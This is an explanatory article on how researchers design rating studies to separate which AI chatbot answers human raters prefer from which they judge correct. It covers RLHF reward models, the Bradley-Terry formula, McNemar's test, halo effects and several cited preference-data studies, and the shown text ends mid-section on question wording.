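# Experimental designs for separating what raters like in AI answers from what they judge correct

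## Approval, judged correctness and actual correctness

Developers of AI chatbots rely on human ratings to find out which answers are good. Usually, a rater (also called an annotator or labeler) reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Thousands of these picks go into training the language models that write the answers, and into public rankings of those models. A pick records which answer the rater liked better, but not whether the rater believed it or whether it was true. Researchers have developed several experimental designs that collect more than the pick, so that they can measure how much approval, judged correctness and actual correctness differ.

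### How comparisons train and rank models

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization procedure shifts the language model toward answers that score well. A survey with the same title (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

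According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain only the question, the two answers and which answer the rater preferred. Some projects let raters say how much better the preferred answer was, but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced those grades to a win or loss before training.

To turn wins and losses into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It gives every answer a score, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the two scores alone:

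P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer wins about 73% of the time if its score is one point higher than the other's, and about 88% of the time if it is two points higher. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change how often each answer wins, so comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

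A reward model's scores reflect whatever influenced the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes the reward model, which approximates human preferences, from the true reward, which is unobserved. If raters favor long answers, long answers score higher, whether the raters took length as a sign of accuracy or just enjoyed the detail. Similarly, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

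Developers and the public also use comparisons to rank finished models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models. The visitor votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page, the site's web-programming leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model to score each AI model rather than each answer. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation out of the vote, but the length and tone of the answers can still affect votes. LMArena, which operates the site, tells users that their preferences have already influenced how labs train models and which ones they release.

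For some requests, a preference is nearly all that researchers can collect. Lambert contrasts choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which readers judge mostly by taste, with asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. The preference label looks the same in both cases. Lambert also warns that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong, or both may be right.

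### One pair, three records

Suppose a user asks who first reached the South Pole. One answer is just "Roald Amundsen, in December 1911." The other is three paragraphs long. It confidently states that Robert Falcon Scott was first, dates his arrival to January 1912, describes the ponies, the motor sledges and the climb up the Beardmore Glacier, and ends with the deaths of Scott's party on the return march. Nearly every detail in the longer answer is accurate, but it gets the question wrong, because Amundsen had reached the pole about five weeks before Scott.

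A researcher can collect three records about this pair. *Approval* is a rater's answer to "which do you prefer?" or an overall quality score. A *correctness judgment* is a rater's answer to "which is correct?" or, for a single answer, "does this contain a factual error?" The *gold label* is a record of which answer is correct, in this case the short one. Researchers must establish it independently of the raters under study, for instance from a reference work or a calculation, because a majority vote of those raters would repeat any mistake that most of them share. A rater makes a *judgment error* when their correctness judgment disagrees with the gold label.

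Crossing approval with the correctness judgment gives four possible raters.

| Prefers | Judges correct | What the two replies reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | Long answer | The rater is mistaken about the fact |
| Long answer | Short answer | The rater has the fact right and likes the wrong answer anyway |
| Short answer | Short answer | The rater has the fact right and likes the right answer |
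| Short answer | Long answer | The rater is mistaken about the fact but likes the right answer |

A rater who votes for the long answer may believe Scott won the race, or may know that Amundsen did but prefer the story of the expedition or give credit for all the accurate detail. When a rater prefers one answer and judges the other correct, the choice is *discordant*. The vote alone doesn't show whether a rater is discordant or mistaken. More time and a search engine may help a mistaken rater, but they won't help one who already has the fact right. Raters often miss factual errors, so both explanations need to be considered. Even when a rater prefers the answer they judge correct, that judgment may not be the reason for the preference. A rater who thinks Scott was first might have preferred the long answer even after learning otherwise.

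The same problem arises in real preference data. Liu and colleagues reproduce an item from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma." Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone, and we cannot tell from the label which of these qualities influenced the choice.

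To assign gold labels, researchers have to decide what counts as "correct". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gave their annotators a worked example about who won the Euro 2024 football championship. One answer names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. The guidelines rank the Spain answer higher because the user asked for the winner. A researcher who labels answers by their main claim would mark the Spain answer correct and the England answer wrong. One who counts any factual error would mark both wrong, so the pair would no longer have exactly one correct answer.

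### The two-part identity

Take a set of pairs, each with a short and a long answer of which exactly one is correct, and have raters name one answer in reply to each question. The three records then fit together in a single line:

P(long preferred) − P(long correct) = [P(long preferred) − P(long judged correct)] + [P(long judged correct) − P(long correct)]

Each P is a share of the pairs, or of the ratings where several people rate each pair. The left side is how much more often raters prefer the long answer than it is correct. On the right, P(long judged correct) is subtracted in the first bracket and added in the second, so it cancels and the equation always holds. The first bracket is the *approval-judgment gap*, the difference between how often raters prefer a type of answer and how often they judge it correct. The second is the net error in judgment, the difference between how often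 they judge it correct and how often it is correct.

In an invented example, a rater compares a long and a short answer in each of 100 pairs. The long answer is correct in 40 pairs, but the rater judges it correct in 50 and prefers it in 62. Approval therefore exceeds actual correctness by 22 percentage points, made up of an approval-judgment gap of 12 points and a net judgment error of 10. Someone who had only the preferences and the gold labels would see the 22 points but couldn't tell how much came from a taste for length and how much from errors in judging correctness. Someone who had only the preferences couldn't tell whether the rater favored long answers too much, because they might be correct 62% of the time.

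The net error can be much smaller than the number of judgment errors, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the long answer is right in 40 pairs and the short answer is right in 60. If the rater wrongly picks the short answer as correct in 10 of the 40 and the long answer in 20 of the 60, that makes 30 judgment errors in 100 pairs, but a net error of only 10 points. The approval-judgment gap cancels in the same way. If the rater prefers the long answer while judging the short one correct in 17 pairs, and does the reverse in 5, the gap is 12 points even though 22 choices are discordant. Even when the gap is zero, a rater may often prefer one answer while judging the other correct, and a study that reports only net figures can hide this.

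The identity is arithmetic and does not identify causes. Its parts keep their meaning only if all three shares refer to the same pairs, and if the preferences and judgments come from the same raters or from comparable groups. Researchers can include ties and "both are bad" votes only after deciding how to count them. The identity also cannot show whether a rater likes an answer because it seems true or finds it true because it reads well. Psychologists call the second pattern a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. A halo effect moves part of the influence of length out of the approval-judgment gap and into the judgment error, so a small gap does not prove that length had little influence.

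### When a gap is a bias

Preferring a clearer or kinder answer is not in itself a mistake. A reader who can follow only one of two explanations has a good reason to choose it, even if they suspect the other is more exact. A judgment error conflicts with the gold label, so it is an error whatever the ratings are for, but an approval-judgment gap is a bias only relative to a stated purpose.

Developers usually state the purpose of ratings in their instructions to raters. In their guidelines, Wang and colleagues instruct annotators to generally prefer answers that are easier to understand. Length should not affect the ranking in most cases, though annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers. Under these rules, favoring clarity is part of an annotator's job, but favoring length for its own sake is not.

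The purpose of the ratings can change within one project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even in those evaluations, labelers were to favor the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not seem to be high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be. So they could choose a much more helpful answer with a small inaccuracy for a question about packing for a trip, but not for one about a drug dose.

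Raters also have to understand the purpose in the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They add that people often give an opinion when asked, even if they have no settled view. An approval figure may therefore mix several standards with some guesswork, which would carry over into the gap a researcher computes from it.

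### Terms for the designs

In a *within-rater design*, the same person answers both questions or sees both versions of an answer. In HelpSteer3, for example, each annotator scores both answers in a pair for correctness and overall helpfulness, then ranks them. In a *between-rater design*, different people answer the two questions or see the two versions. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), for example, one group of crowdworkers marked errors, and another scored the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5.

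Using separate groups prevents a rater's impression from one question from affecting their answer to the other, but it also hides discordant choices, where a rater prefers one answer and judges the other correct. Suppose one group prefers the long answer in 62% of pairs and another judges it correct in 50%. The gap is 12 points, but if the same people had answered both questions with those totals, their choices could have been discordant in anywhere from 12% to 88% of pairs.

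A *cue* is a feature such as length, confident tone or agreement with the rater's opinion that may sway raters without making an answer more correct. Ordinary answers usually differ in both cues and content. The two South Pole answers differ in length, detail and truth, so votes on that pair can't isolate the effect of length, however many are collected. Researchers therefore use a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one answer that they intend to differ only in a cue. For example, they might compare the one-line Amundsen answer with a wordier version that makes no further claims. Hosking and colleagues varied tone by adding instructions, hidden from the annotators, that told the model to answer as if it knew the topic very well or as if it were unfamiliar with it. Such instructions can change an answer's facts as well as its tone, so the researchers checked a subset of the outputs for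 errors themselves.

The two-part identity does not apply directly to a well-made counterfactual pair, because both versions are right or both are wrong. The researcher instead measures how far the cue shifts preferences and correctness judgments while actual correctness stays fixed. This is a different *estimand*, the quantity a calculation is meant to estimate. The approval-judgment gap over a set of natural answers, the share of discordant choices, and the change in preference when an editor doubles an answer's length are three different estimands. All three can be called "length bias," which is partly why estimates of that bias vary between experimental designs. Liu and colleagues see a similar choice in reward modeling, where the analyst must decide whether to estimate the preferences of an average person, a subgroup or one individual before asking whether the comparisons can identify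 them.

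## Asking the same rater which answer is preferred and which is correct

The most direct way to find discordant choices is to ask the same person both questions about the same pair of answers. The weakness of this within-rater design is that the reply to one question can influence the reply to the other. Much of the work in such a study goes into limiting or measuring that influence.

### Running the study

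The researcher collects pairs of answers that differ in the feature under study, such as length, and shows each rater one pair at a time. For each pair, a computer randomly chooses which answer appears on the left and whether the rater first sees "which do you prefer?" or "which is correct?" The rater replies to both questions before moving on.

Random placement matters because some raters favor whichever answer they see first. If the long answer were always on the left, that habit would look like a preference for length. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of human comparisons in seven languages, annotators chose answer A in 58% to 64% of untied judgments on every criterion except safety. They may have favored the first position, or the better answers may have appeared there more often. With random placement and enough pairs, good answers would appear in both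 positions about equally often, which would leave position as the likely cause. Even with random placement, though, a rater may favor the left-hand answer on both questions, and their two replies will then agree more often than their opinions do.

The researcher must also decide whether to allow ties. When exactly one answer is correct, a forced choice on correctness makes the results easy to tabulate, but raters who don't know the fact have to guess, and they may pick the answer they like. The PRIMEAPE form therefore let raters choose "I am not sure" or a tie. When both answers may be right or both wrong, forcing a choice makes little sense. In *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025) gave annotators separate options for "both are good" and "both are bad". On a truthfulness question, these options distinguish two accurate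 answers from two inaccurate ones.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose a rater compares a long and a short answer in each of 200 pairs, with no ties allowed. These are invented results.

| | Judges long correct | Judges short correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Prefers short | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The rater prefers the long answer in 140 of 200 pairs (70%) and judges it correct in 120 (60%), so the approval-judgment gap is 10 percentage points. The rater's choices are discordant in 40 pairs (20%). In 30 of these, the rater prefers the long answer but judges the short one correct, and in the other 10 the reverse is true. The gap depends only on the difference between these two counts: (30 − 10)/200 = 10%.

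To check whether chance could explain the imbalance, researchers use a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the rater had no overall tendency to prefer long answers beyond judging them correct, each discordant choice would be equally likely to fall either way, and the 40 would split close to 20 and 20. McNemar's statistic measures the departure from an even split:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

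If the long-run split were even, about 5% of studies would give a value above 3.84, and about one in 600 would give a value of 10 or more. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 16 points.

McNemar's statistic ignores the 160 pairs on which the two replies agree. If the same 40 discordant choices had come from 2,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 10, but the gap would be only 1 point. A researcher should therefore report the size of the gap and the share of discordant choices alongside the test. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If 20 people rate 10 pairs each, a few raters who strongly prefer long answers could account for most of the 30, so the analysis has to allow for differences between raters.

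The table uses no gold labels, so the 30 choices in the upper right may come from a rater who is right about all 30 facts and prefers the wrong answers, or from one who is wrong about all 30.

### How often the replies conflict in existing data

Several datasets record both a preference and a correctness judgment from the same rater. For the correctness judgment, they usually ask which answer is more truthful instead of which is correct, so a rater can choose one even when both contain errors.

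The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair was annotated by two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each annotator compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, gave an overall preference, and said whether the preference was clear or slight.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how often MultiPref annotators contradict themselves. They looked at comparisons where an annotator rated one answer better on at least one quality and worse on none. In 2,707 such comparisons, annotators preferred the other answer overall only 0.6% of the time, or in about 16 cases. When the researchers replaced each annotator's own judgments of the qualities with the other annotators' average judgments, the figure rose to 28.8%.

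The analysis behind the 0.6% leaves out every pair in which truthfulness favors one answer and helpfulness the other. Discordant choices are most likely in those pairs, so the 0.6% is not the share of all choices that are discordant. The 28.8% largely reflects ordinary disagreement between people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators disagreed about the winner in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, even after excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Still, an annotator's judgments of the separate qualities match their own overall preference far better than other annotators' preferences. Annotators may base their preferences on the qualities as they see them, or they may adjust their judgments of the qualities to fit an answer they already like.

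HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA released before HelpSteer3, shows a similar pattern. Its annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues, citing the paper that introduced the dataset, note that a person's judgment of an answer's correctness agrees almost perfectly with the same person's judgment of its overall quality.

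PRIMEAPE makes a stronger effort to keep the judgments apart. Its 15 annotators compared 2,205 pairs on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice in two or three sentences. The English pairs came from the ELOQUENT shared task, a competition to build systems that predict human preferences. The instructions told annotators to judge each criterion "without considering their judgments for other criteria". Annotators also checked facts when needed and spent about 12 minutes on each pair, so their judgments were probably better informed than those of casual visitors to a chatbot ranking site.

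In one published example, a user asks for Chris Tucker's first movie. One answer names *House Party 3*, from 1994. The other names *Friday*, from 1995, but then says his debut was *Panther*, from the same year. The annotator cited a source for the 1994 film, chose the *House Party 3* answer on both truthfulness and overall quality, and rated the two answers as tied on the other three criteria.

Annotators called truthfulness a tie in 72.4% of pairs, though, and overall quality a tie in only 13.8%. Even if every overall tie was also a truthfulness tie, annotators preferred one answer overall but found the two equally truthful in at least 58.6% of pairs (72.4 − 13.8). That minimum is 10% for the Urdu pairs and 93% for the Spanish ones. Annotators judged one answer more truthful and the other better overall in at most 27.6% of pairs, the share with a truthfulness winner. The real figure is probably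 much lower, since they favored different answers on different specific criteria in only 10.2% of pairs.

Whether a researcher finds a gap can depend on how they count these ties. Suppose a rater calls correctness a tie in 70 of 100 pairs and prefers the long answer in 49 of those. In the other 30, the rater judges the long and short answers correct 15 times each, and always prefers the answer they judge correct. If the researcher drops the ties, the gap is zero. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, the rater prefers the long answer in 64% of pairs and judges it correct in 50%, a gap of 14 points. Both results are accurate, because the rater tends to prefer the long answer when the two seem equally correct but never prefers it over an answer they judge more correct. Readers can see this pattern in the full table, including ties, but not in a single gap figure.

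People can prefer one answer while judging the other better in a particular respect. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people for an overall choice and for judgments of two or three attributes in each of 23 cases. On the 21 cases the researchers had picked because AI judges disagreed about them, two raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. In one case, a user had asked, "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" One answer played along with the joke while noting that the sum is 2 in standard math, and the other firmly corrected the user. Four people preferred the joking answer, one preferred the correction and two chose neither. Six judged the correction more rigorous, so at least three people preferred the joking answer even though they judged the correction more rigorous. Both answers give the right sum, however, so the conflict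 is between preference and rigor, and the raters may have agreed completely about the facts.

### Similar item ratings, different overall preferences

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) found a gap between detailed ratings and overall preference. More than 100 disabled participants each read a short story containing subtle ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, along with two sets of comments on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one set. The researchers compiled the other from disabled people's comments, editing first drafts by GPT-4o. Participants believed that both sets came from AI. For each sentence, they rated how far they agreed with the phrases each annotator had marked as ableist, the explanation and the suggested correction. After reviewing both sets in random order, they said which annotator they preferred.

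Agreement with the sentence-level comments averaged 72.3% for both the AI and the human annotator, and ratings of their marked phrases, explanations and corrections did not differ significantly. Yet 43.9% of participants preferred the AI annotator overall, 23.4% preferred the human and 32.7% had no preference. Participants praised the AI's consistency and accessible style.

This result suggests that style can decide a preference when people find the content about equally good. The averages don't show whether the people who preferred the AI had also rated its comments higher, so we can't tell how many people's preferences differed from their ratings. A 5-point scale may also miss small differences that a direct choice would reveal. Agreeing with a comment is also not quite the same as judging it correct, especially on a subject where disabled annotators often disagreed about which sentences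 were ableist. The overall question always came last, so the study can't show how asking it first would have changed the answers.

### Why the replies may agree too often

The halo effect is the best-known threat to the design. In the worked example, the rater preferred the long answer and judged the short one correct in 30 pairs. Suppose that in 15 of them, liking the long answer had led the rater to judge it correct. The share of long answers judged correct would rise from 60% to 67.5%, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 2.5, and McNemar's statistic would fall from 10 to 1, even though the rater's preference for long answers had not changed.

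The two ratings can correlate without a halo effect, because a model that gets its facts right may also write clearly, and a factual error is a good reason to dislike an answer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) illustrates this problem in essay scoring, where good writers tend to do well on several traits at once. Human raters' scores for different traits of an essay had raw halo values of .54 to .74, but the leftover halo ranged from .00 to .26 after a statistical model accounted for the expected scores. When the researchers calibrated the human scores together with those of AI judges, the leftover halo for the same human raters rose to between .36 and .59. Estimates of a halo effect from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

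Researchers get clearer evidence by altering an irrelevant detail and checking whether the ratings change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked a language model to evaluate business models and added a line naming a backer. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk raised the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with naming an unknown person.

Hosking and colleagues ran a similar test with people, presenting answers that a model had written for one request as answers to another. These answers should be less relevant than the model's other answers, but no less fluent or factual. From the errors that annotators marked, the researchers concluded that annotators struggled to separate these qualities from overall quality. A person who decides that an answer is bad may assume that it contains more errors. The annotators gave no overall scores, so an overall impression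 can affect correctness judgments even when nobody asks the rater for a preference.

A wish to appear consistent can have the same effect. A rater who has just chosen the Scott answer may hesitate to admit that it is wrong, or may assume that the researcher will take conflicting replies for carelessness. Unlike a halo effect, this can happen only after the rater has answered an earlier question. Some raters may do the opposite, because being asked two questions in a row and told to judge each independently can suggest that the replies should differ.

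The first question may also change how a rater reads the answers, which researchers call a carry-over effect. Someone who has just checked when Amundsen reached the pole may prefer the short answer because they know the long one is wrong. Their preference is sincere, but they might not have checked without the correctness question. Researchers can measure this effect by asking each question to a separate group.

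### Separate screens, random order and delays

Putting the questions on separate screens and not letting raters go back prevents them from comparing their two replies side by side or changing one to match the other. They can still remember what they chose, and the answer they liked still makes the same impression on them. PRIMEAPE's form put all five questions on one page. Mikhailov and colleagues tested separate questions only on AI judges. Asking about each criterion in its own call lowered agreement with the human labels by an average of 0.2 points on a 100-point measure, and by 3 points when the judges also had to explain their answers. The human labels came from people who had answered everything on one form, so these results can't show whether separate screens reduce the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues instead suggest giving a knowledgeable group of annotators precise instructions,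 several examples and training, which they expect to help only partially.

Counterbalancing means that half of the ratings start with the preference question and half with the correctness question. Suppose the gap in the worked example is 14 points in the 100 pairs where preference comes first and 6 points in the 100 where correctness comes first. The average is still 10, but the 8-point difference suggests that thinking about correctness first brings preferences closer to correctness judgments, or that stating a preference first widens the gap. The average doesn't describe either order, so a researcher should report the gap for each.

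Alternating the order is also less useful after the first pair, because raters then know that a correctness question is coming and may check facts before stating a preference. A researcher can avoid this by asking for all preferences in one block and all correctness judgments in another, with half the raters starting on each block, though only the first block is free of carry-over.

A delay between the blocks gives raters time to forget their earlier replies, but also time to change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer again in 51 (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called an answer much better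 and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not all of the other 32% were reversals. The sample is small, and choices about personalized answers may be less stable than judgments about facts. But if raters can change their answers to the same question this often, a researcher can't assume that every mismatch between the answer a rater prefers and the one they judge correct reflects a real difference between the two judgments.

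### Separating real conflict from noise

Noise can make choices discordant even when a rater prefers the answer they believe is correct. Suppose a rater has a settled opinion on each pair but gives the opposite reply with probability e, independently each time. Two replies to the same question then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so an agreement rate of 68% corresponds to e = 0.2. If the rater's preference and correctness judgment rested on the same opinion, and each reply had this error rate, 32% of choices would be discordant because of noise alone.

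When both questions are equally noisy, the discordant choices fall evenly on both sides and the expected gap is zero, but unequal noise can create a gap. Suppose a rater leans toward the long answer in 140 of 200 pairs and always states a matching preference. The rater judges correctness from the same opinion, but a quarter of those judgments contradict it because the rater finds the question harder. The rater then judges the long answer correct in 105 of the 140 pairs and in 15 of the other 60, a total of 120. The gap is 10 points, as in the worked example, and McNemar's statistic is (35 − 15)²/50 = 8. A researcher would see a statistically significant preference for length over correctness, even though the questions differ only in how hard they are to answer.

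To estimate the noise, the researcher can ask some questions twice. In the second session, raters answer the same question as before for a random share of pairs and the other question for the rest. Suppose 9.5% of repeated preferences and 14.7% of repeated correctness judgments change. Under the simple model, the error rates are 5% and 8%, and noise alone would make about 12% of choices discordant (0.05 + 0.08 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.08), which could account for more than half of a 20% discordance rate. Noise can create a gap no larger than the difference between the two error rates, which is 3 points here, so it could not explain a gap of 10 points.

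## Asking separate groups and changing the wording

Researchers can ask one group of raters which answer they prefer and another group which answer is correct, so that the reply to one question doesn't affect the reply to the other. This between-rater design doesn't remove the halo effect, though, and its results also depend on the wording of each question and whether raters reply with a score or a choice.

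### What separate groups hide

With separate groups, researchers can't count discordant choices. They can only use the totals to calculate limits on how many there would have been if the same people had answered both questions. If a is the share who prefer the long answer and b is the share who judge it correct, the discordant share is at least |a − b| and at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. In the worked example with 200 pairs, a is 70% and b is 60%, so the discordant share could be anywhere from 10% to 70% based on the totals alone. It was actually 20%.

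Collecting many ratings of each pair narrows the range. Suppose 90% of one group prefer the long answer in a pair and 20% of the other group judge it correct, while in a second pair the two figures are reversed. The gap over both pairs is zero, but calculating it separately for each pair shows that at least 70% of choices would have been discordant. This approach needs many ratings per pair because, with only four raters per group, chance alone could produce large differences on single pairs.

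Separate groups also make the estimate of the gap less precise. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval was about 4 to 16 points. With 200 independent replies from each group and the same totals, it would be about 1 to 19 points, and each group would need roughly 470 replies to match the original precision. Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by having both groups rate the same pairs and comparing the groups pair by pair. They should also assign people to groups at random, because otherwise differences in the groups' tastes or knowledge could look like an approval-judgment gap.

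### One group scores quality, another marks errors

The 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues is an early example of this design. Its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the problems the researchers found in human ratings don't depend on the models' age. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of these, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets.

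One group scored quality from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group checked each output for ten types of error: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting beyond a chatbot's limits, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. The researchers barred anyone from joining both groups.

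To find out which errors went with low quality scores, they fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the score from the error marks. It gives each type of error a weight, the number of points by which the predicted score falls when that error is present. Lasso penalizes large weights, which pushes those of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusals had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones.

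The penalty doesn't explain this difference. In the common version of Lasso, if the error types are uncorrelated, the penalty lowers each weight by about 0.01/[p(1 − p)] points, where p is the share of outputs with the error and 0.01 is the setting Hosking and colleagues chose. An error found in 1% of outputs would have to lower scores by about a full point to get any weight, which may be why the four rarest types got none. But annotators marked factual errors in about 6% of outputs and refusals in about 2%, so the penalty should have reduced the weight of refusals more.

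Factual errors may have had a low weight because raters noticed them and didn't mind, or because they never noticed them. The researchers told the error group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them twice as much per pair as the quality group, which had no instruction to check anything. A reader can see a refusal at a glance, but may need several minutes to discover that a date is wrong. Because the two groups were different people, the study can't show how many of the quality raters knew about the errors in the outputs they scored highly.

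Unreliable error marks can also lower an error type's weight in the regression. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, annotators' agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs contain a factual error, and each error lowers the quality score by exactly one point. If annotators mark 60 of those 100 and wrongly mark 30 of the other 900, the marked outputs will score only 0.62 points below the unmarked ones. Factual errors could therefore get a lower weight than refusals even if raters cared about both equally. Whatever the reason, the regression shows that the quality scores carried little information about the factual errors that the other group marked, which is a problem for anyone who trains a model on such scores.

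### Factual errors that were not there

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included the mismatched answers described earlier, which a model had written for a different request. Annotators rated these lower than the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time, so most were paying attention.

Annotators had instructions to penalize correct but irrelevant information only for relevance, not for factuality or self-contradiction. They still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not rise in the same way.

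So the error marks were biased, even though a different group gave the main quality scores. If annotators also see extra factual errors in ordinary answers they find poor, the marks will correlate with low quality scores partly for reasons unrelated to facts. That would raise the weight of factual errors in the regression, while disagreement among annotators would lower it. We can't tell which effect was larger.

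### Checking for errors before scoring quality

The annotators who marked errors also scored each answer's quality at the end of the form. This gave the researchers two sets of quality scores for the same answers, one from people who had just checked for errors and one from people who had never seen the error checklist. For almost every type of error, the first group's scores correlated more strongly with the error marks. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that the checklist changed what people paid attention to when they scored quality.

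The order of the systems changed too. Among people who only scored quality, Falcon 40B came first with an average of 3.79, just ahead of MPT 30B with 3.76. Among those who had checked for errors, MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66. Annotators had marked fewer errors of most types in MPT's outputs, although slightly more factual ones. The differences are small, but a developer choosing between the two models could have reached a different decision depending on whether the form also asked raters to check for errors.

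Priming probably doesn't fully explain the stronger correlations. A person who thinks they have found an error is likely to lower their own quality score for it, but someone else who missed it won't. Quality scores and error marks would therefore agree better when they came from the same person, even if the checklist had no effect on attention. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing one checker's quality scores with a different checker's error marks. If those scores still matched the error marks better than the quality-only group's scores did, the checklist itself would be the likely cause.

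### Ratings and choices

Hosking and colleagues asked one group for scores and the other for yes-or-no marks, so the groups differed in reply format as well as in the question. The same problem would arise if one group scored the quality of single answers and another chose the correct answer from a pair.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested the effect of format separately. The researchers took 720 pairs of answers from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic and recruited 33 people on a graduate computer science course. Each person rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Two people labeled each pair. The instructions were general and didn't define "quality". The researchers then inferred each person's preferred answer in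 each pair from their ratings.

People agreed with one another only slightly more often when they chose between answers than when they rated them. Two people's choices matched in 59% of pairs, and the preferences implied by their ratings matched in 54%. After correcting for chance agreement, the figures were .40 and .38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The study found little evidence that choices are more reliable than ratings, though developers often collect choices for that reason.

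The same person's ratings and choices matched only 60% of the time. In most mismatches, the person favored one answer in one format but gave equal ratings or "no preference" in the other. In 12% of cases, people chose one answer but rated the other higher. Only about a quarter of the pairs that produced strong disagreement among people in one format did so in the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure related but different things. Ghafouri and colleagues cite older evidence for this idea from a 1971 experiment by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher numerical value. But Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't ask anyone to repeat a judgment in the same format. When people in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated their own comparisons after three days, only 68% of their choices stayed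 the same, so ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the 40% mismatch between formats. Studies comparing preferences with correctness judgments should use the same format for both. Otherwise, researchers may mistake the effect of a rating scale for a difference between what people like and what they judge correct.

### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the wording of a preference question and kept everything else the same. Participants first learned a delivery game on a grid. Most moves cost a point or two, reaching the destination earned 50 points, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three questions:

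- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The best path can depend on whether the question is about points scored or quality of play. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may score more points over three moves than one that heads straight there, but driving away is the worse decision. The researchers calculated how well each standard predicted people's choices.

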